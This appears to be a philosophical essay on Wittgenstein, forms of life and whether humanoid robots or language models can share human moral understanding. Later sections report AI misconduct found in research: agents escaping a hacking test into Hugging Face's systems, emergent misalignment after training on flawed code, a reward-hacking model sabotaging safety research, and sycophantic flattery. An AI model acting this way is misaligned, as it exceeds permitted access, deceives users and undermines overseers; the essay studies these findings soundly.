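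For the fourth step, Sunday Grève imagines an alternative history in which humanoid robots have always lived among human beings, in roughly equal numbers. The robots sweat, sleep, get drunk, go through puberty and have children, and their bodies may differ from ours only in the central nervous system. For thousands of years nobody has looked inside a skull, so nobody knows about the difference. This society's words for "human", "intelligent", "sentient" and "alive" cover both groups. When someone discovers the difference, he says, neither group has a good reason to conclude that the other never really felt anything, because the words developed as names for what they all share.

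Sunday Grève then argues that our own psychological words also developed among people who knew almost nothing about brains, so they should apply to such humanoids too. Searle would say that if we found no brain in the robot's head, we ought to regard it as an ingenious dummy. Sunday Grève asks us to imagine that a best friend's head springs open over dinner and reveals only wires, while the friend calmly begins to explain. Few people would immediately conclude that their friend had never had a thought.

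Fuchs could reply to the first step that if "eating" means what a creature does to stay alive, a thing that isn't alive cannot eat, and if it means only putting food in one's mouth, a thing can eat without ever being hungry. This is a good objection to a robot that only imitates eating. It is much weaker against the humanoids in the story, who have working digestive systems and would presumably collapse without food. Sunday Grève points out that they might even count as alive on some definitions of life.

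The appeal to the history of our words is weaker. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and it still did not apply to pyrite, even when prospectors mistook pyrite for gold. By contrast, after the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, people went on calling both of them jade. Ignorance of what was inside therefore does not settle whether "pain" works like "gold" or like "jade". That depends on what we use the word for. Since we teach it while comforting children, and use it to ask for help and to give it, "pain" does seem more like "jade". But this needs an argument about pain, which the alternative history alone doesn't provide. Sunday Grève himself allows that our concepts could be flawed, which is why he sometimes says only that machines can "probably" qualify.

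He also suspects his opponents of bias. He thinks people now deny a full mental life to anything that isn't alive, just as they once denied it to other races and then to animals. He grants that a biased view may be true, so Fuchs's point about hunger still needs an answer.

If the argument succeeds, it covers very few machines. Sunday Grève deliberately limits it to a humanoid whose life matches a human one in every observable respect, and he finds it hard to believe that anybody would want to build one. A care robot that closely resembled people would have its own artificial form of life. On his account, a dog shares no part of our form of life, and the same might be true of the robot. This seems too strict, because a dog and a toddler who both burn themselves on a stove have something in common, even though only the toddler will later talk about it. But his main argument doesn't depend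 on the strict view. It needs only the claim that sharing the whole pattern of human life would be enough for a machine to share our form of life.

### What anyone could seriously mean

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, starts from the same remarks of Wittgenstein's and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He asks when a machine would be a *person*, meaning a being whose killing would be at least as wrong as killing a healthy adult human. In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow imagines a hospital in a power failure. A doctor can keep only one of two patients on life support, and her choice may haunt her for years. Then the hospital's diagnostic computer, which converses as well as any colleague, begins to draw on the remaining power. The doctor must give up either the computer or the surviving patient, and the computer begs her to consider its interests. Sparrow proposes that machines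 will be persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first.

People easily grow fond of robot toys, so it is not enough that somebody might agonise over the computer. Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people?*, adds the requirement that a *reasonable* person would face the dilemma. He thinks that judging this requires distinguishing what people can say from what they can really mean. Words such as "grief", "remorse" and "murder" have their sense in a shared moral life, which includes the tone of voice, facial expression and demeanour that go with using them in earnest. Suppose the doctor tells her husband over breakfast that she let a colleague die in the night. He will take her seriously, but if she then explains that she means the computer, he will wonder whether she is joking or ill.

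Sparrow suggests judging what people say about robots by what they go on to do. Someone may say he doesn't want to hit a robot because it would hurt the robot. But if he wouldn't bury it and mark the grave, as he might for a pet, or turn to his friends for comfort after switching it off, he was probably speaking figuratively.

An obvious objection is that this test would have favoured bigots. Wittgenstein's slave-owning masters could not have said seriously that they had wronged a slave. Sparrow replies that he isn't making moral standing depend on whether people actually recognise it, since they may well fail to respond as they should. He is asking whether our concepts give us any way to recognise a machine as a person. The reply works for the slaves, who weep and bury their dead just as their masters do, because the masters have all they need to recognise them as people. It shows less about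 machines, because the husband's alarm at breakfast reflects the computers he has known, and he might sound quite different after twenty years with another kind.

In the same paper, Sparrow connects personhood with responsibility. We can hold a machine responsible for what it does only if we can punish it, and we can punish it only if an unjust punishment would wrong it. So a machine that nobody could wrong would not be a moral agent. It might still judge very accurately whether other people's acts are right or wrong, but it is hard to see how it could understand remorse from experience if nothing it did was ever its fault.

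Sparrow's earlier paper gives a more direct reason for doubt, based on the machine's face and body. He describes a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in small lights. An engineer explains which pattern of lights means pain and which means happiness, and we adjust our behaviour to spare the machine suffering. Then she comes back and tells us she was reading from the wrong manual. We now have no idea what the machine feels, and we start to wonder whether it feels anything. This general doubt does not arise with people, because we see their pain in their faces.

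Sparrow thinks the doubt would return even with an android that looked exactly like a human. It might deceive us for a time, but once we knew that somebody had designed it, we could always ask whether its expressions matched anything inside it. We would then have to conclude that it had only ever been a clever imitation.

*Machines as Persons?* (Cherry and Hanfling, 2015) begins with a story that seems to bear him out, E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*. A student called Nathaniel falls in love with Olympia, whom he has watched through a window, and learns by accident, from a quarrel between the two men who made her, that she is an automaton. But Olympia had never behaved much like a person. She sat still for hours, danced in rigid time and said little besides "Ah!", and Nathaniel imagined the rest. His discovery only confirms what his friends had already noticed. The case of the friend at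 the dinner table is different, because the discovery of the wires conflicts with years of ordinary friendship.

### A humanoid brought up among people

Suppose a couple adopt a baby, Iris, who is a humanoid of the kind in the alternative history, though neither they nor anyone around them knows it. When she falls over and cries, they blow on her knee and teach her to say "hurt". She complains when her brother takes her turn on the swing, and they scold her when she takes his. At sixteen she has an accident, and a surgeon finds circuits where her brain should be. Unlike Swampman, she has had the childhood that her habits come from.

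The doubt about the filing cabinet arose because only the manual linked its lights to pain. Nobody needed a manual to understand Iris. If an engineer now told her family that her smiles had always meant pain, they would answer that she smiled at her birthday cakes and screamed when she broke her arm. Her parents also taught her the word "hurt" in the same way they taught it to her brother.

A more specific suspicion is that a company designed Iris to win affection, in which case her sympathy could be a sales technique. That is a good reason to ask whether she was kind only when someone was watching, and whether she ever kept her brother's secret to her own disadvantage. We would ask the same questions about a charming human, and Iris's family has sixteen years of evidence to answer them. If the answers are good, the claim that she only *seems* kind becomes like the thought about the children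 in the street, which one can state but can't keep believing. To this extent, her case counts against Sparrow's claim that knowledge of the design must destroy our attitude. That claim is least convincing for someone whose family has lived with her since she was a baby.

In a footnote, Sparrow leaves room for artificial beings with organic bodies. He suspects that our attitude to them would depend partly on whether they were individuals with their own history or replaceable manufactured units. Iris has a history, but suppose her makers kept a copy of her memory and could load it into a new body within a week. If her brother crashed the car with her in it, he would have done something closer to breaking her arm than to killing her. He would have less to feel remorse for, and Iris herself might not see why others cared so much about wearing seat belts. Winch counted death among the notions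 that shape human ethics, and her relation to it would differ from that of the people around her.

A machine raised with a human brother would not be wholly cut off from the human form of life. Her human parents could not be restored after they died, so she would learn what it is to lose someone for good. She could also come to understand her brother's fear of dying, much as people come to understand fears they don't have. But a human upbringing alone would not give her a human life, because she would also have to be as impossible to replace as her brother is.

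Nobody knows how to build Iris, and imagining her doesn't prove that anyone could. But the example undermines the claim that moral understanding requires human biology. Someone who had argued with Iris about unfairness for sixteen years and still denied that she understood "unfair" would have to say what her brother had that she lacked. Answering "a brain" would not explain why that difference mattered. Present language systems, which have no bodies, raise separate questions.

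### What the comparison overlooks

Donatelli (2023), in *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life*, focuses more on what happens to human activities when people hand them over to artificial intelligence than on whether machines could have minds. He draws on PI §§466–471, where Wittgenstein asks what people think *for*. Fewer boilers explode when engineers calculate the thickness of the walls than when they guessed it, so thinking is sometimes useful. But Wittgenstein also asks whether a man brings up his children because he has found it useful. A father who did so would have missed most of what being a father involves.

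Machines can often match or surpass people at reaching a result. Donatelli fears that if we judge an activity by its result alone, we will keep the technique and lose the life around it, and will then be unable to tell whether the exchange was good. Caring for the sick is one of his examples. Medicine has a specialised concept of pain, which a machine might use to give every patient the right dose at the right time. But people also learn what pain means in human life from how they treat the sick, whether generously or callously, as a son does when he sits up all night with his father.

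He also thinks people may lose confidence in their own authority. When someone continues a series of numbers or calls a decision unjust, she speaks in the name of arithmetic or justice, and nobody else can do this for her. Artificial intelligence tempts people to distrust such judgments, and it often reaches its results in ways nobody understands, so people can only check the conclusions. Even if a machine gave Daniel an excellent answer about whether to tell his friend about her husband's job, he would still have to face her afterwards. If he told her that the machine had advised his choice, he would be hiding behind it, as Cavell's bank clerk hides behind the bank's rules.

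Donatelli offers this as a warning and gives no evidence of how far it has come true. He recalls that Plato feared writing would damage memory, and allows that new techniques can make new forms of life possible as well as close off old ones. The warning does not count against Iris, who would not be a tool and might well be the one sitting up with her father. But it is a reason not to decide whether a machine shares our form of life by comparing its answers with ours, since an adviser could answer all of Daniel's questions correctly without having a friend it could lose by getting one wrong.

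## Language models trained on human text

A *language model* is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People regularly ask such programs about secrets, wills and quarrels, and Daniel could already ask one his question about his friend's husband. A language model has no human biology and no childhood, but it has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. It is therefore a test of whether the background of moral understanding can be learned from a written record.

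### How a model learns

Engineers first train a model to predict text. After each stretch of writing, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error is −log *p* (natural logarithm), which is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The training program then slightly changes billions of numbers inside the model to reduce such errors. To predict how people finish a sentence that begins "It was unfair of him to", the model has to learn something about what they call unfair.

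A model with only this training continues a text but does not reliably answer questions, so engineers train it further on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the engineers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. In a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model also criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. Developers now also train models extensively on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

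Training a language model partly resembles what Wittgenstein calls training. The model learns from examples, approval and disapproval, and nobody gives it a complete rule. But a child cries, follows a pointing finger and hands things back before she learns the words that build on these responses, whereas a model learns the words first and raters shape its conduct afterwards. The model has no cry of pain for the word "hurt" to replace, and it did not grow up with siblings who could treat it unfairly, for example by taking its turn on a swing.

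The model also needs far more examples than a child does. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a research competition. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, more than a hundred thousand times as much. That text includes court judgments, apologies, advice columns and family letters, but it leaves out most of what people show by a look or a tone of voice.

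Wittgenstein and Cavell did not consider a case like the language model, which has nearly all our words but has never taken part in the physical activities in which people use them. Wittgenstein's builders have only four words, but they use them while working with slabs. The figure in Cavell's garden has a body that struggles and cries out, and the visitor wonders what lies behind this behavior.

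### Whether matching a pattern is taking part

In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, denies that a model becomes a participant in a human practice by absorbing the written record of it. His argument starts from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. A machine can produce numbers that match the results of addition without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can assess what one does, correct it and ask for a justification.

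Fenoglio takes the details from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as *scorekeeping*. Speakers keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. If Daniel tells his friend that her husband's job is safe, she may rely on it, ask how he knows, and blame him if it turns out he was lying. Fenoglio says that when she talks to a language model, she alone keeps score. She enforces the standard of correctness, only people answer for the consequences, and the model's words count only if a person takes them up. He thinks a more capable model would not change this but would make it easier to forget.

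Fenoglio's claim about correctness fits actual conversations badly. Suppose a woman asks a model how to divide her late mother's furniture, and it suggests equal shares by value. She objects that her brother nursed their mother for two years. The model withdraws its suggestion, explains why the nursing matters and applies the same point to the savings. It may also correct her by pointing out that she has left out a stepsister. Fenoglio can reply that she decides whether to accept the correction, but she would also decide that with a human adviser.

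His argument about accountability is stronger. If the advice splits the family, the woman has to face her brother at Christmas. The brother can complain to the company, but the model has no friendship or standing among the neighbours to lose. Unless the product stores the conversation, the model will have no record of giving the advice.

Correction during training has lasting effects. When raters mark down a cruel answer, the engineers alter the model, and it then answers many other people differently. Fenoglio regards this as constraint rather than learning from reasons, "because there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". This is an odd objection, since he also holds, with Wittgenstein, that understanding is not an inner object in people either. A better question is whether the model can state the reason, apply it to a case no rater has seen, and keep to it when a user wants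 a different answer.

Fenoglio would say that such tests measure the wrong thing. His criterion is a being's position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction it, and he holds that no behaviour can prove it has this position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give the position to an artificial system. But the three-year-old who shouts "Not fair!" when he wants more cake does not fully have it either. His father treats him as if he did, and keeps doing so because the boy begins to respond with reasons. Behaviour therefore gives people grounds for granting or refusing the position, even though it does not prove that a being has it. Fenoglio is right that models are not answerable for their advice at present, but he has not shown that their abilities are irrelevant to whether they could become answerable.

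### Rules that a machine has to interpret

Whether or not a machine takes part in the practice, it has to act on what people tell it. *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) applies Wittgenstein's point that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A machine may find a reading that fits the words of a rule but that its makers would never approve. If told to make people happy, it might work out that happy people smile, and that the most efficient way to get smiles is to paralyse everyone's face. If its makers added a rule against paralysis, it could still find some other unwelcome reading.

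Badea and Artus compare this with the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade the wedge, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made the game dull. The rules had never mentioned skill or artistry, and Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued these things until the wedge threatened them. Moral rules can also leave out values that people notice only when they are threatened. They add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world, so a program that only plays chess can do little harm however it interprets its instructions.

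Language models have made the simplest form of this problem less pressing. A current model asked how to make party guests happy suggests food and music, because it has learned from human writing how people understand such a request. Anthropic relies on this understanding in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It gives reasons there for most of its guidance and generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. The document can't spell out how to apply every sentence, just as the teacher couldn't spell out for the pupil how to apply "add 2" after 1000. The model has to learn most of this from earlier training on human text.

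But a model can know how people would take an instruction and still act against it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fenoglio, the models were pursuing a narrow test goal and combined exploits that nobody had foreseen, until human monitors intervened. He concludes that the people who set the goal and the permissions remain accountable, which seems right. Unlike the flying wedge, which broke no rule, the intrusion broke one that everyone already knew, so it is doubtful that the agents merely misread an ambiguous rule.

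Badea and Artus propose to "show, not tell". Developers would build the machine's reasoning around values such as honesty, judge its character by its conduct, and set an example themselves. Some values could be *relational*, such as being trusted by particular people, because those people can report whether they trust the machine. But flattery also wins approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily, and later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. A child can also learn to please instead of being honest, but over the years her friends may notice and stop confiding in her.

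### Signals that no human taught

Machines do better at some tasks without human examples. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from a database of human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself (Lyre, 2019, *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*). It beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. A machine that argued moral cases against itself would need another standard of success, because no such rule determines whether Daniel should have broken a confidence.

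In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) let pairs of simple artificial agents develop signals without human text. Each agent had one of three states, which its partner could not see. To earn the reward, both agents had to act correctly on both states. At each of ten steps, they could send one of six meaningless tokens or stay silent. Agents acted correctly on their partner's state 33 per cent of the time without messages, which is chance, and 91 per cent of the time with them.

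The researchers trained ten pairs separately, and no two pairs arrived at the same code. When they tested 90 combinations of agents from different pairs, the messages gave almost no benefit on average and hurt performance in 51 of them. An agent responded to a token from another pair's agent as if its own partner had sent it. So the agents had something like a convention, which could have been different and worked only among those that had learned it together.

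The agents could also detect when a message went wrong. Each agent received an echo of its last token, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a random one. A mismatch made the agent more likely to speak at the next step, and what it then sent helped its partner. Control agents, trained with echoes from a different round of the game, did not react to mismatches. Wu and Xiao conclude that an agent keeps track of the token it intended to send and compares it with the echo. Wittgenstein's distinction between seeming right and being right applies here in a limited way, since the agent can detect a difference between what it meant to send and what seems to have gone out.

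The researchers still set the standard of success by writing the reward. An agent cannot dispute that standard or reproach its partner for sending a misleading token. Fenoglio describes similar conventions among language models as stable patterns that become norms only when people treat them as norms, and this description fits these agents well. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate signals without human biology or human teaching, but calling someone unfair takes much more than coordination. A language model differs from these agents because its words already have a place in disputes about fairness. This is also why Wu and Xiao exclude language models, since a model that says "I" may only be repeating how people talk.

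### From bad code to bad character

Researchers can test how a language model goes on from moral examples. Jan Betley and colleagues did so almost by accident in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to programming. The model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the selected questions. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and it proposed Nazi leaders as guests for an imaginary dinner party. When the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

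The researchers also trained a comparison group of models on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user explained that he needed it for a class on computer security. In this group, the bad conduct did not spread. Since the code was identical, the models must have picked up on the difference between betraying someone who trusts you and giving him what he asked for.

The 6,000 examples fit many continuations, as the pupil's numbers up to 1000 did. A model could learn from them to put flaws into code, to harm whoever asks for help, or to behave as a villain would. In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for something like the third. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. The model's answers got worse when the researchers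 strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training the model on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the damage.

In "Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy" (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues explained why the model does not learn the narrower lesson. They trained models on bad medical advice, and could produce one that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing elsewhere. The general solution fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable. For a model trained on human writing, "be a bad adviser" seems to be a more natural way to go on than "be a bad adviser about medicine and a good one about everything else".

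An Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid (2025) found the same effect without deliberately harmful examples. A model learned to cheat on programming tests during training, and then tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. People similarly don't consider someone a liar for bluffing at poker.

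Bad conduct in these models spreads from one area to others, much as we would expect in a person. If we learned that a plumber secretly leaves gas joints loose, we would not trust him with our children either. McDowell held that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, and these models seem to link the vices in a similar way. But the bad conduct spreads much further than it would in a person. A programmer who had spent a month writing faulty code for a dishonest employer might become careless or cynical, but she would hardly start admiring Himmler, because her affections and memories would keep most of her character in place. The experiments suggest that a model's good conduct is less firmly fixed than hers, though so is its bad conduct, since a few hundred examples were enough to restore the good.

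### Good answers and moral competence

A language model trained on thousands of discussions of a moral dilemma may reproduce a good answer without understanding why it is good. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the facsimile problem in "A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models" (2026). They distinguish giving appropriate answers from giving them because of the morally relevant considerations, and they recommend testing models on cases that are unlikely to occur in their training text.

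One of their examples is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The story contains many of the words that occur in discussions of incest, and a model that judged by this resemblance would condemn the man for incest. A competent judge would see that what makes incest wrong is absent here, and might ask instead how the child will feel about having a grandfather who is also their biological father.

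In "Discerning What Matters" (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested whether models notice what matters. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than ordinary people on short cases from existing tests. But when the researchers wrote new stories that mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than ordinary people. McDowell's account of salience would lead us to expect such a difference. The writer of a short dilemma has already picked out what matters, so the reader only has to weigh it, whereas the girl who sees a boy standing alone at a party has to pick him out herself.

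Language models share some human mistakes in moral judgment and also make others. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models with a sample of Americans in "Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making" (2025). People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow, and the models showed this tendency more strongly. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced the biases to the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, rather than to the prediction of human text.

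Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2025) found that some models reversed their moral choices when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Human judgments, including those of philosophers, also shift with irrelevant details such as the order of two cases. Still, someone who changed his mind about which of two people to save because of a label would seem not to be judging the case. His answer would be like that of Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then unexpectedly writes 1004.

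These studies used models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Developers can train a model on both kinds of label, but that would correct the known error without showing what odd mistake the model will make next. Haas and colleagues were still asking in 2026 for tests that could tell competence from imitation, so high scores on the older tests do not establish which of the two a model has achieved.

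### Moral agency without consciousness

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) considers whether an AI system could have a morality of its own, judging by its moral reasoning, intentionality and reflection. Opponents reply that a system without consciousness or a living body only resembles a moral thinker on the surface, and many people would say that no test result could matter because a language model feels nothing. The paper leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness, but the philosopher Jen Semler argues that it does not.

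Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks us to imagine building a robot that is a moral agent without making it conscious. A state is conscious, in her sense, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. She argues that a moral agent must act for reasons, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong, and that none of these abilities requires consciousness. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without having any particular experience, and use that belief when she packs her passport.

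The concept of pain looks like the hardest case. Semler grants that her robot would not know what pain is like. But it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. For moral understanding, she uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one's own, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. These are reasoning abilities, and a robot could have them without feeling anything. We understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

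Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, holds the opposite view. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly as we do but have no experience. She accepts that we need not have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with it, but thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. On her view, the octopus example does not support Semler's position, because the people who worry about octopuses have all been hurt themselves.

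Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because we know of no being that has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain how having felt pain helps a person understand quite different suffering. Someone who has only felt ordinary sadness may badly misunderstand a friend's depression, and may understand it better by listening to the friend.

Wittgenstein gives Semler some support here. In *Zettel*, a man sticks a needle into himself and gets a pain, when what he needed was the concept of pain. But Wittgenstein also thought that this concept grows out of how people respond to pain, by crying, tending and comforting. Semler's robot has a list of truths about pain, and it is not clear that the list would make it stop what it was doing when a child screamed. She says that it could *desire* that others be well. If that desire played the role in its life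 that concern plays in ours, interrupting other plans and persisting when nobody was watching, a follower of Wittgenstein would have little reason to ask for an inner feeling as well.

Semler's argument that moral agency does not require feeling gives only limited support to the view that language models are moral agents. Semler's most persuasive example is a zombie who has harmed someone, knows why it was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. By definition, this zombie does everything a human does, so it has a body, a past and neighbours who remember what it did. A language model may be able to write the zombie's apology, but it does not have the life in which the zombie would have to act on that apology. If Semler is right, lack of feeling alone does not exclude such a model from moral agency, but the model might still lack steady concern, as the experiments on flawed code suggest.

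Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, supposes that non-conscious moral agents exist and reason about morality as competently as we do. Semler argues that preferring a human doctor to such a machine is not prejudice, even though we have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors. The machine could not itself be wronged and would have no felt emotions, which matters in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. For example, a son deciding whether his father should have another operation might get equally sound advice from either doctor, but only the human doctor could feel sorry if the operation went badly.
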